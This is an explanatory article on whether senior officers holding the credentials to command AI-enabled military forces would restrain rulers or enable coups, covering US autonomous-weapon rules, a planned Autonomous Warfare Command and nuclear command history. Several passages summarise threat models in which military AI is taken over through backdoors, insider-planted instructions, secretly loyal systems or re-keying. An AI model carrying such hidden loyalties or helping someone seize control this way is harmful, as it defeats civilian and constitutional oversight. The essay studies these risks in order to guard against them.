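# Senior Officers as Gatekeepers of AI-Enabled Forces: A Check on Rulers or a Route to Military Power

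## What does it mean for officers to be gatekeepers of AI-enabled forces?

AI-enabled forces are armed forces in which AI systems do much of the sensing, planning, moving or firing that soldiers used to do. Somebody still has to switch such a force on and tell it what to do, and senior officers are the obvious candidates. If a handful of generals and admirals come to hold the codes needed to start the machines, a ruler will be unable to use force without them, just as rulers used to depend on a whole army of soldiers. These officers might refuse to help a ruler who breaks the law, but they might also demand something in return for their help or use the force for their own ends.

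Suppose a president loses a vote in the legislature and orders a brigade of autonomous ground robots and armed drones to surround the building and let nobody in. The brigade's control software accepts an order of this size only when it receives the president's command together with a credential that one general holds. The credential is something like a digital signature, a secret that only its holder can use and that the software can verify. The general reads the order, thinks it is illegal and does nothing, so the robots stay in their depot.

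The general is a *gatekeeper*, a person whose consent or action is required to use the force. She has *negative control*, the power to prevent the force's use. She does not have *positive control*, the power to make the force carry out an order, because her credential does nothing without the president's command. The president also has negative control, and only the two together have positive control.

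The general's political position would be quite different if the planners had worried that an enemy might kill the president in the first hour of a war, and so had made the software accept her credential alone. She could then send the brigade wherever she liked, and the president would have only his office and whatever obedience she felt she owed it. The organisation chart would look much the same in both cases.

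### Why rulers have needed many people

Without the robots, the president would need many people to cooperate, including the brigade's commander, the officers under her, the drivers and the soldiers at the doors. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar build their argument on this dependence in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research institute that studies AI strategy. They observe that even dictators, to stay in power, need soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy going. They say human reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders has been "a crucial check on power" throughout history, and an AI workforce loyal to one person would remove that check.

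Even soldiers who would shoot without a qualm have constrained rulers, because they wanted something in return. Heather Roff, writing on the political science blog Duck of Minerva in 2016, started from the theory that leaders stay in office by satisfying a "winning coalition" of the supporters they depend on. A ruler who governs by violence has to keep the people who carry it out content with pay, status or other goods, and those people are corruptible, jealous and fickle. A ruler doesn't have to reward autonomous weapons in this way.

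*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence as AI takes over their work, points out that a government also cannot do too much harm to the part of the population where it recruits its police and soldiers. If it does, they can overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else does.

This check was not very tight. Forethought itself counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and a coup by soldiers needs soldiers who obey the plotters or at least keep out of their way. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview of August 2025, Davidson argues that American troops are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal to it too, which makes it very hard for a president to get their active help in overturning the legal order. Much depends on the country, though, and soldiers in a weaker democracy may have no such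 expectation. The safest historical claim is that needing many people made illegal force difficult and uncertain.

Automation reduces the number of people who decide whether to use force. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) defines autonomous weapon systems as those that select and engage targets without further human intervention. Its standard example is a drone that loiters over a battlefield, finds a target and fires a missile at it. People are involved only when engineers design the system and when somebody decides to deploy it. Decisions at these two stages replace choices that thousands of soldiers used to make individually, and senior officers are more likely to control deployment than design.

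Something like this is already visible on a small scale. DroneXL (2026), a trade publication whose account needs some caution, reports that China's armed forces demonstrated control of 200 drones by a single operator early in 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that his main fear about such weapons is that too few "fingers on the button" would be enough to run a drone army with no other human cooperation. A month later, in CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he imagined ten million drones controlled by one person or a small group, and asked "who is holding the button and who can say no".

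Some invented numbers show how the risk changes when one person, rather than many, can refuse an order. Suppose an illegal operation needs thirty company commanders and collapses if at least ten refuse, and each refuses with a probability of 20%, independently of the others. The operation then collapses about 6% of the time. If each commander's probability of refusing is 50%, it collapses about 98% of the time. If one general with a credential replaces all thirty, the figures are 20% and 50%. The general is therefore a better safeguard than an obedient army but a much worse one than a reluctant army. Real soldiers watch one another before they decide, so their refusals are not independent, which brings the army's chance of stopping the operation somewhat closer to the general's. However, a president can choose one general with far more care than he can choose thirty company commanders.

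The general's refusal is also blunter than the soldiers' was. In the illustration, she can keep the whole brigade in its depot, but once she releases it, no soldier can refuse to act at a particular door. An article on the military affairs site War on the Rocks notes that American soldiers learn that they do not have to follow unlawful orders, whereas autonomous weapons will not disobey. Shany and Shereshevsky give a reason to doubt that building the law into the weapons would fully solve this problem. The laws of war permit soldiers to use force against legitimate targets but do not oblige them to, so a soldier may hold fire where a machine that obeyed the law perfectly would still use all the force it was authorized to use.

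A person can be one of the few people a force depends on and still have little power. A reader's comment under Roff's post on Duck of Minerva describes riot-control robots that still need remote human supervision. Their operators could be fewer than today's police, monitored more closely through digital records, and gathered in a few buildings where a few armed loyalists could control many unarmed operators. Each operator could in principle refuse orders, but that means little with an armed loyalist standing over them. Senior officers have rank, a staff and usually some troops of their own, so the argument about gatekeepers concerns them more than technicians.

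### Four uses of one credential

Forethought identifies the heads of the leading AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely leaders of an AI-enabled coup. In its argument, senior officers are among the people whose reluctance has restrained rulers, but they might also seize power themselves once their subordinates' reluctance no longer matters.

A *military coup* is an illegal seizure of government by members of the armed forces. As Davidson describes it on AXRP, a senior general usually sends battalions to take important buildings and announces victory over the radio. In an *executive coup*, a sitting head of government illegally removes the limits on his own power. This tends to be slow, working through packed courts and a compliant legislature, and observers may disagree about when the coup happened. Davidson's example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy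 democracy for decades in the last century and was widely considered authoritarian by 2020.

In the opening illustration, the president wants to shut out the legislature, but the general blocks this executive coup by withholding the credential, and the legislature meets the next morning. This outcome makes gatekeepers look attractive.

Suppose instead that an armed crowd is marching on the legislature and the president lawfully orders the brigade to ring the building and protect the people inside. The general distrusts him, or sympathizes with the crowd, and again withholds her credential. She has now blocked a lawful order and left the legislators unprotected. In both cases, the control system shows an order to the brigade without the general's credential. The cases differ in the facts about the crowd and the president's intentions, and in a legal judgment that other authorities may not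 share. Forethought asks what an AI system should do in a constitutional crisis when authorities disagree about what is legal. A general would face the same question, probably with less time to think about it.

She could also extract concessions by telling the president she will release the brigade once he restores the army's budget and drops an inquiry into two of her colleagues. He agrees, the brigade moves, and outsiders see a normal chain of command at work. Roff's point about satisfying the people who do the violence applies here, but the president now has to satisfy only the senior officers rather than a whole army. Blocking lawful orders and extracting concessions are both forms of *military veto*, the ability of officers to block a government's decisions by withholding force or threatening to withhold it.

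Finally, the officers may take power. If the software accepts the general's credential alone, she can send the brigade to the legislature and the presidential palace. If it also requires the president's command, she cannot do this, but she can still keep the brigade idle while another general's troops arrest the president. This is the second of the two dangers that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes, in which the security apparatus lets the government fall. Scholars of civil-military relations call the broader problem the guardianship dilemma: armed forces strong enough to protect a state can also threaten it.

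The credential is the same in all four versions of the story. The software verifies that it is genuine but has no access to the general's reasons for using it. If a state gives her the power to block unlawful orders, she can also block lawful ones and bargain over both, whatever the regulations require. To take power, she would also need either positive control or an ally with his own forces, so her ability to do so depends more on how engineers and lawyers set up the system. Forethought suggests, for example, that orders to large groups of autonomous weapons should need approval from several people. This is a kind of *threshold authorisation*, a rule that an order is valid only if at least *k* of *n* key-holders approve it.

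### What would have to be true

The story rests on three assumptions, and no country is known to have met them at scale. The most obvious is widespread autonomy. Forethought says the AI it describes is far more capable than today's and could run robots that fully replace human soldiers. Amodei notes that most of the weapons in use in Ukraine are not fully autonomous, and he told CBS News that current AI is nowhere near reliable enough for weapons that fire without human involvement. Fortune (2026) quotes the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying in February that the department does not want to use AI to develop such weapons. Amodei and the Pentagon were then in a bitter contract dispute, so both had reasons to choose their words carefully. Parnell was also describing the department's intentions, which can change.

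Officers could be gatekeepers even if the army were only partly automated. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A general who held the credential for the automated units near the capital might matter a good deal even if most of the army were still infantry.

The credential must also be impossible to bypass. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a survey of the problems that very fast AI progress could bring, lists political subversion, backdoors (hidden means of access), instructions inserted by insiders, and cyber-attack as ways to take over the AI systems that run a military. Forethought adds that a ruler or a company with exclusive access to advanced AI might secretly build a separate force. In any of these cases, whoever controlled the force would not need the general, even though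 she still held her credential.

She may lose it even if her own units stay secure. Davidson suggests on AXRP that a plotter might need the secret loyalty of only about 10% of the military's AI systems, provided that the other 90% default to inaction in a constitutional crisis. The figure is a guess made in conversation, but it shows how gatekeepers could fail to protect a constitution. A general could withhold nine of every ten units and still not stop a president who controls the tenth, if nobody acts against it.

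The last assumption is that officers control the credentials, but nothing in the technology requires this. In one of Forethought's illustrative scenarios, military officials buy AI-controlled robots during a confrontation with a rival power. The head of state insists that the robots must obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which takes priority when the two conflict, so in some circumstances the robots carry out his illegal orders. No general in the scenario holds a credential. Davidson says on AXRP that he thinks such an arrangement might even be legal under current US law.

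Officers who start with the credentials may not keep them. A ruler who controls the technicians could try *re-keying*, or replacing the credentials a system accepts so that control passes from the old key-holders to new ones. In the illustration, the president who meets a refusal on Monday might by Wednesday have given control of the brigade to a different general or taken it himself.

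## Who can authorise, withhold or redirect military AI today?

Different people can start, stop or redirect an AI system at different points in its life, and the published American rules on autonomous weapons contain nothing like the general's credential. Some people approve the system for service, order its deployment or release its weapons. Others issue the credentials that authenticate commands, write the software, load the data, maintain the communications and computers, or supply spare parts. Depending on what someone withholds, a weapon might stop within seconds or be unaffected for a year.

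Most of the detail below is about the United States, because it publishes far more of its rules than China does. The rules give no figures for speed, so the speeds below are estimates based on how such systems work.

### Approval to field a weapon

Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The current public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines autonomous weapons much as Shany and Shereshevsky do. It distinguishes them from semi-autonomous systems, which engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has chosen.

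In the United States, three people must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary of defence for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking officer. The weapon needs a second approval before it enters service, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. At both stages, the officials check that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", that the weapon stays within the time and area its operators intended, that it resists tampering, and that lawyers have reviewed it.

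This is a threshold authorisation in which all three key-holders must agree. The vice chairman, the only military officer among them, has negative control because he can block a weapon but cannot field one without the two civilians. The process is also fairly easy to bypass, since any one of the reviewers may ask the deputy defence secretary to waive all of it in cases of "urgent military need". Under the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, which is included in the AGORA database of AI laws, the defence secretary must now notify the congressional defence committees of any waiver within 30 days and explain the reasons for it. In a constitutional crisis, the committees might therefore not learn of a waiver for weeks.

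Many systems never reach the reviewers. The exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases, crewed platforms or unmanned vehicles by shooting at objects rather than people. The directive doesn't apply to cyber capabilities or unarmed platforms. Software that only recommends targets to a human may not count as an autonomous weapon either. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that this distinction is out of date because the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike is now itself a weapon system.

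A refusal at this stage could delay a new weapon for months or years but would not affect robots already in the depot. The directive might still help an officer who receives an illegal order. It requires combatant commanders to use each weapon consistently with its testing and approval, and a modified weapon needs a new review if its intended targets or surroundings differ substantially from those already approved. If the president told a commander to turn battlefield robots on a legislature, the commander could cite these rules. But the rules bind people, and a robot might go to the legislature whether or not anyone had broken them.

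Outsiders cannot easily tell whether an officer has ever used the Pentagon's autonomous weapon review to block a weapon. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the department could not comment on the review of any particular system (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023).

### The revision that President Trump ordered

On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the defence secretary, now also called the Secretary of War, 90 days to update the directive. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the update must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". It must also fit the memorandum's general policy, which includes adopting AI faster and reducing barriers to deployment.

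The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September. No revised directive has come to light, though the Pentagon may have issued one without attracting notice. Trump also ordered a classified annex by the same deadline, and it could contain rules on authority that the public will never see. It is still unclear whether the vice chairman will keep a place in the review.

An officer who doubts an order could find some support in the memorandum, which defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". An order with an unlawful aim seems to fall outside that definition, but there is no procedure for deciding who judges the aim. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for protecting civil liberties. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz, Council on Foreign Relations) presents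 this as accountability within the military chain of command rather than to external regulators.

Legislators have mostly worried about issues other than who controls military AI. In a letter about the revision, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how it would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops by mistake, and doubted that 90 days was enough time for analysis. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill on 10 June that emphasises human judgment and ultimate human responsibility, while urging the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. A requirement for human judgment would rule out some uses of AI, but it wouldn't determine whether a general, a defence secretary or a president exercised that judgment.

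### The order to deploy

Under American law, the chain of command runs from the president to the defence secretary, and from the secretary to the combatant commanders. These four-star officers command American forces in one region, such as the Pacific, or for one function, such as special operations. The law lets the president change this chain, so even a combatant commander's place in it depends partly on the president.

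The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff is the country's highest-ranking officer and the president's principal military adviser, but is not in this chain. The law forbids the chairman to command any of the armed forces. The president may send orders through the chairman, who could delay or argue against them but has no legal power to stop them. The vice chairman has more formal say over new autonomous weapons than the chairman has over the deployment of existing ones.

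A combatant commander could hold up a deployment within minutes by refusing to pass on the order. The delay would last until the president or the defence secretary found another officer to give it, which might not take long if the commanders below were willing to take orders directly from Washington.

The same commander usually has considerable positive control too. Troops and crews expect to follow their commander's orders without seeing the president's signature on each one. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require an autonomous weapon to verify that the president approved its deployment. Unless the Pentagon has added such a check elsewhere, an automated brigade would be closer to the dangerous version of the opening illustration, in which the general's credential is enough by itself and only the law restrains her. Controls on nuclear weapons are much stricter.

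### Weapon release

The person who releases a weapon is usually far below the rank of general. That person is the operator who picks the target for a semi-autonomous weapon, or whoever activates an autonomous one. The Pentagon requires clear procedures for trained operators to switch the system on and off, but it doesn't require a person to approve each strike. An autonomous weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the intended time and area must stop or request more input.

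An operator who refuses to fire affects the mission within seconds, but a supervisor can replace them. A senior officer can do more by writing the rules on when operators may fire, or by ordering a whole unit to hold fire.

A revision of the military's targeting doctrine suggests how this may change. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report republished by NDTV, says the Pentagon approved the revision in April 2026 without announcing it. The text is unclassified but not public, and the latest public edition dates from 2018. According to Bloomberg, the revision describes humans as initiating actions today and envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

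These passages come from a new chapter about the future and don't authorise any particular weapon. The document also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of strikes in their areas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That statement describes current practice, so it is compatible with the doctrine's different expectations for the future.

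If the military does move in this direction, operators will lose positive control (the ability to make a strike happen) before they lose negative control (the ability to prevent one). An operator who only monitors the system can still prevent a strike if he notices the problem and reacts in time. The decision to strike moves to whoever activated the system and set its mission, who is more likely to be a commander than an operator.

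### Credentials that authenticate commands

The public rules are least specific about who can give orders to military AI, the point that matters most to the opening illustration. Directive 3000.09 requires anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity that reflect the harm an intruder could do. It refers repeatedly to "unauthorized parties" but doesn't list the authorised ones. It doesn't specify who holds command credentials for an autonomous weapon, how many people must approve an order, or who can issue new credentials. Trump's memorandum calls for AI systems that are "steerable, and controllable" but doesn't specify who should steer them.

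Classified documents may contain more detail. Trump gave the defence secretary, the director of national intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency 120 days to develop, with help from other departments, a joint strategy for managing AI risks, including baseline security practices. The strategy, which senior White House officials were to review before publication, could affect how credentials are handled. Alternatively, there may be no general rule, and each weapon's program office may have made its own arrangement with the manufacturer. A commander might then have formal authority over a fleet while a technician or contractor held the credentials needed to operate it.

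How quickly a refusal took effect would depend on how long the robots could operate without a new credential from the general. Suppose each robot accepts the president's orders for 24 hours after it last received a valid one. If she sends her last credential at noon on Monday, he can still use the robots until noon on Tuesday. Shortening the period to one minute would make her refusal almost immediate, but an enemy could then paralyse the brigade by jamming its radios for two minutes. Planners will want the longer period if they are thinking mainly about war, but probably the shorter one if they are thinking about coups.

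Whether a credential lets its holder block the use of a military AI system (negative control) or order it (positive control) depends on what else the software requires. Anyone who can re-key the system, and so change which credentials it accepts, is in a stronger position than someone who only holds a credential.

### Software, model updates and mission data

Someone who can change an AI system's software may not need to give it an order. Suppose the president has lawfully posted the robot brigade at the legislature with orders to admit everyone on a list. On Sunday night, a technician removes 40 names. On Monday, the robots turn 40 legislators away, although nobody has issued a new order or asked the general for her credential. The list is part of the robots' mission data, which specifies where a system may go, whom it should recognise and what counts as a threat.

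The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires tests to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a system's autonomy algorithms, partly so that they can correct unintended behaviour. This is a sensible safety rule, but it also makes the power to issue updates more valuable to anyone who wants to redirect a force.

The department's newer software rules put some checks on this power. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, approved an instruction called "Accelerated Mission Software" that took effect on 8 September 2026. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* reports that the instruction requires the department to treat the automated pipelines that build and deliver software as critical infrastructure, and to authorise and monitor them. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a human must review and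 approve any AI-generated change to security-critical or safety-critical functions. Teams must also record which models and versions they used.

According to MeriTalk, developers and their teams are accountable for the code, and the reviewer doesn't have to be a commander. People several ranks below senior officers, or outside the armed forces, may be able to alter the behaviour of the machines those officers command.

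Withholding software updates usually takes effect slowly. A drone with last month's software still flies, though it may perform worse each week as the enemy learns to deceive it. Withholding mission data could matter sooner, because a weapon without current maps or target descriptions may be useless for a particular operation. Malicious changes can take effect as soon as the systems install them. At this point in the system, the power to redirect is therefore faster and more dangerous than the power to withhold.

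### Can the supplier say no?

Companies write much of this software, and one of them has tried to limit its use. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the Pentagon asked for "full, unrestricted access" to Anthropic's models, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Amodei objected to the weapons use because the models were unreliable, as he also told CBS News, although he thought autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence. The Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude, Anthropic's model, or any other frontier model inside an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service, so the two sides were arguing more about future permission than about a weapon already in service.

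The dispute became a legal battle over a supplier's relationship with the government, so a ruling is unlikely to settle which officer may withhold an AI system from a president.

Trump's memorandum tries to remove this kind of leverage. Agencies must use contracts or other means to ensure that no company can block the use of an AI system on which American forces depend. They must also ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change such a system without the federal government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. Google's contract with the Pentagon reportedly gives the company no veto over lawful operations, which leaves the government to judge, at least at first, what is lawful.

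A company's ability to cut off a system depends on where the software runs. A company that hosts a model on its own servers could block access within minutes. If the government has a copy on its own computers, the company may be able to withhold only future versions and technical help. The Pentagon's new software instruction strengthens the government's position by requiring contracts to give the department enough rights and data to maintain and modify software over the long term.

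These rules move power from companies to the government without specifying who in the government receives it. "Federal Government knowledge and approval" could mean the approval of a program manager, a combatant commander, the defence secretary or the president. Someone plotting a coup from within the military or the White House would probably welcome rules that stop a company from switching the system off. But a company with that power is an unelected gatekeeper, and its executives have not sworn an oath to defend the constitution.

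### Communications, computing and maintenance

A remotely piloted drone becomes useless to its pilot within seconds of losing its radio link. A more autonomous drone may continue its mission, and designers often intend this because enemies jam radios. Autonomy therefore gives an officer who controls the communications network less power to stop the drones. If she cuts the link after they have left, she may make things worse, because nobody can then recall them. Withholding computing power would quickly stop a system that depends on a distant data centre, but would do much less to one with an onboard computer. Refusing to repair and recharge machines might take days or weeks to have an effect, depending on how heavily the machines were used.

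Many people and organisations hold these resources, including service logisticians, network managers, data-centre operators and private repair firms. Public documents don't list them all in one place. Most have only negative control. For example, a technician can refuse to charge a drone but can't choose its destination.

A memorandum on counter-drone weapons shows that many offices can delay a system without openly refusing it. On 28 September 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to speed up approvals for these weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* lists the obstacles he wanted to remove, including permission to connect to military networks, access to radio frequencies, and safety and legal reviews. Every rejection now needs a signed explanation. If an office fails to reply within 30 days, the requester must tell the secretary's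 front office.

These rules cover only counter-drone systems and do not change the rules for using them in operations. But they show how a civilian leader can make quiet obstruction harder, because an official who could once have let a request stall must now either approve it or refuse it under their own name.

### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

The armed services currently divide most of these powers over drones and robots among themselves. Hegseth wants to bring much of this work together under an Autonomous Warfare Command, which he announced on 30 September 2026. The National's *Pentagon to form new autonomous warfare command for drones* (2026) quotes him as calling it "a four-star combatant command with service-like authorities". Combatant commands normally use forces that the Army, Navy and other services have trained and equipped, but this one would apparently do some of the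 training and equipping itself. In the same speech, Hegseth announced a 20% cut in the number of posts for generals and admirals, so fewer senior officers would share authority, and one of them would gain the new command.

The Pentagon has asked for $54.6 billion in the 2027 budget for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which manages drone development. That is about 240 times this year's $226 million.

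The new Autonomous Warfare Command doesn't yet have a commander. Vincent (2026) obtained a Pentagon memo dated 30 November and reported it on 2 December in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The memo set a deadline of 7 January 2027 for sending President Trump the Pentagon's choice of commander and aimed for an initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* notes that the Senate would have to confirm a four-star commander. The two people planning the command are Owen West, a Marine veteran and former Goldman Sachs trader who was running the Pentagon's technology-buying unit, and Max Strasiser, a senior chief petty officer in the Navy SEALs. Neither is a general, and both report directly to Hegseth.

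It isn't clear how much the commander would actually control in a war. The memo describes a mission to bring the armed forces and industry together to build and sustain large numbers of cheap unmanned systems. West and Strasiser wrote in a letter of 19 October, reported in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, that combatant commanders must be able to "wield" the systems in combat and that each theatre should build its own mix. Under this plan, the new commander would mostly supply the systems. The Pacific commander would send the drones into action, while the Autonomous Warfare commander would have great influence over which drones existed, how their software worked and who knew how to operate them.

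Other details suggest a larger role. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will set up a component command for the new organisation. Component commands usually supply a combatant commander with forces to direct. The Army is also creating its own Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, as National Law Review reports, and plans autonomous units in its armour, aviation and engineering branches. The services may well resist handing all of this to a rival headquarters.

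The legal basis is also disputed. Vincent writes that a new combatant command must be authorised in law. National Law Review says the president can create one under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, and cites Trump's re-establishment of Space Command in 2019. That precedent makes its reading more convincing for just creating a command, but budget and acquisition powers like those of Special Operations Command may need legislation. The planners were due to discuss these powers with Congress by the end of December. According to their memo, if Congress does not act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

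The Senate committee has its own proposal for a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command. The command would have a separate budget line, dedicated career paths and authority over operational testing, but less power to buy equipment than Hegseth wants. The House had not adopted the provision when National Law Review described it.

None of the published plans gives the new commander credentials for the whole fleet. But an officer in charge of software, training and supply for most of the country's military robots would come closer to the general in the illustration than anyone does now. She could slow every theatre's operations by withholding updates and spare parts. The Pentagon has either not made or not disclosed the technical decisions that would determine whether she could also stop the robots at once or take control of them.

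### Command in Australia and China

Other countries give their top officers different roles. Australia's Defence Act gives the Chief of the Defence Force command of the whole force, subject to the defence minister's directions. An Australian prime minister who wanted an illegal deployment would face a senior officer in the direct line of command, whereas the American chairman can only advise. That position would also make an Australian chief more dangerous if he or she joined a plot.

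China's constitution puts the armed forces under the Central Military Commission and gives its chairman overall responsibility for the commission's work. The chairman, Xi Jinping, also leads the Communist Party. The constitution gives the vice-chairmen who serve under him no right to withhold consent. They have still had some practical leverage, because the chairman needed them to pass his orders to soldiers and needed the soldiers to obey. An AI-enabled force that accepted orders on the chairman's credential alone would remove that leverage, with no need for a constitutional change.

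## What does control of nuclear weapons show about officers who hold the codes?

Governments have spent eighty years working out who may order the use of nuclear weapons, who can unlock them and how crews can tell a real order from a forged one. Political crises in Washington in 1974 and 2021 and in Moscow in 1991 strained those arrangements. Each time, officials below the head of state either tried to come between him and the weapons or found themselves in that position, and what they could do depended surprisingly little on codes.

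### Always and never

A nuclear force must work whenever the proper authority orders it to, even if an attack has destroyed the capital, and it must never work otherwise. These demands conflict because a lock that stops a deranged colonel from using a weapon may also stop a loyal one from carrying out a valid order if everyone who knew the code is dead. Peter Feaver's *Guarding the Guardians* (1992) uses this "always/never" dilemma to explain how American governments have divided control of the weapons between civilians and soldiers.

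In *NC3 Decision Making* (2019), the historian Alex Wellerstein describes all existing command systems as compromises between the two. He adds that commanders have sometimes resisted codes and locks because they feared an enemy would doubt America's ability to strike back.

The "always" requirement has at times given officers great power. Between 1956 and 1960, according to the historian William Burr (2025), President Eisenhower approved secret instructions that let senior commanders use nuclear weapons if an attack had killed both the president and the vice president. The planners in the opening illustration had the same worry when they made the brigade's software accept the general's credential alone. Eisenhower's instructions ordinarily left presidents in charge, but during an attack the commanders themselves might have had to judge whether both leaders were dead.

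### Authority, ability and custody

Talk of "having the codes" often confuses three things. Authority is the legal right to order a strike. Ability to execute means having the people, codes and communications needed to detonate a weapon. Custody is physical possession of the weapon.

After the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman barred further atomic attacks without his express authority. In 1948 he refused to hand the bombs to the Pentagon, so a civilian agency continued to hold them. Burr recounts that Eisenhower then transferred custody of most of the weapons to the Department of Defense. Officers have since looked after thousands of weapons that they have no authority to use.

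The *permissive action link* is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon, and the warhead will not arm until someone enters the right code. Engineers devised it so that a crew could guard, move and maintain a weapon for years without being able to fire it. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2004) traces the original motive to concern that the forces of America's allies might use the bombs for their own purposes. President Kennedy's administration ordered the locks in June 1962.

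Authentication, by contrast, is meant to prove that an order is real. An American president carries a card of codes, nicknamed the "biscuit", that identifies him to the Pentagon. A military aide follows him with the "football", a heavy briefcase of war plans and communications equipment. When a gunman shot President Reagan in 1981, the card went missing during surgery and turned up in a shoe. Reagan still had the right to order a nuclear strike while the card was missing, and whoever found it did not gain that right.

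The *two-person rule* requires two trained people to act together whenever anyone handles or launches a nuclear weapon. It guards against one person who goes mad, changes sides or is coerced. But both people act on the same order, and the rule doesn't give either one the authority to reject it as unwise.

Nothing like it applies to the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020) explains that he doesn't need the agreement of his military advisers or Congress, and that the advisers must transmit and implement his order. The service's *Defense Primer* (2024) estimates that he would have under ten minutes to decide if enemy missiles were already on their way. But he can't launch anything by himself, and officials worried about a president have looked for a way to intervene through the people who pass his order along.

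### Washington, August 1974

Richard Nixon's defence secretary, James Schlesinger, later said that he had taken precautions in the summer of 1974, when the Watergate scandal was about to end Nixon's presidency. The OSD Historical Office's *Reviving Strength Amidst Turbulence*, a chapter of the Pentagon's official history, describes a scheme under which Schlesinger would vet any order from Nixon or the White House and could cancel it. The writer Blaine Taylor quotes Schlesinger as saying that, at a meeting that July, he told General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to bring him every White House order at once.

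Schlesinger could reasonably ask to see orders to troops, since the president's orders normally reach commanders through the defence secretary. But he had no legal power to cancel a lawful order from the president. His authority over nuclear orders was probably weaker still. Wellerstein notes that William Perry, a later defence secretary, has confirmed that the secretary mainly advises on nuclear use and that a determined president could easily bypass him.

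In practice, Schlesinger could delay an order. According to Taylor, Brown later said that troop orders must go through a high Pentagon command centre, which would normally prevent a president from reaching units without the leadership's knowledge. If Brown was right, he and Schlesinger would have had a chance to object even if Schlesinger had given no special instruction.

It is far from certain that he gave one. The History News Network's *The Fast One James Schlesinger Pulled on the Media* rejects the story because it came from Schlesinger himself and no document supports it. On 8 August, the day before Nixon resigned, Brown sent commanders a message asking for more vigilance. The next day they received two messages under Schlesinger's name, both routine statements about loyalty and the new president, Gerald Ford. General Bruce Palmer, who had led the Readiness Command, found the reminder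 insulting to people in uniform.

Brown's remarks neither confirm nor rule out a secret plan, because they describe normal procedure and would make sense either way. The official history accepts that there was a scheme, but the specific fact it reports is that Schlesinger told journalists about it. The evidence for the nuclear version of the story is even weaker. Coffee or Die, a magazine, says commanders were to check with Schlesinger or Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, before carrying out any nuclear strike that Nixon ordered, but the official history mentions only orders in general.

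A smaller detail is better supported. Burr writes that when Nixon flew to California on 9 August, Ford's military assistants had the football. Nixon's resignation took effect at noon, while he was in the air. So for part of the flight, only Nixon had the authority to order a nuclear strike, but without the football he would probably have had difficulty doing so.

### Washington, January 2021

On 8 January 2021, two days after a mob broke into the Capitol, the Speaker of the House, Nancy Pelosi, phoned General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to ask about President Trump's ability to launch nuclear weapons. Milley told Congress that he had assured her there was no chance of an illegal, unauthorised or accidental launch (Milley, 2021, *General Milley's 8 January phone call with Speaker Pelosi*). He then called in the vice chairman, the watch officer from the Pentagon's command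 centre and several others to go over the procedures, and told the acting defence secretary about Pelosi's call.

The Arms Control Association's *The Military Role in Nuclear Command and Control* repeats a press account in which he told the staff to follow the procedure no matter who called or what they heard, and added, "I'm part of that procedure."

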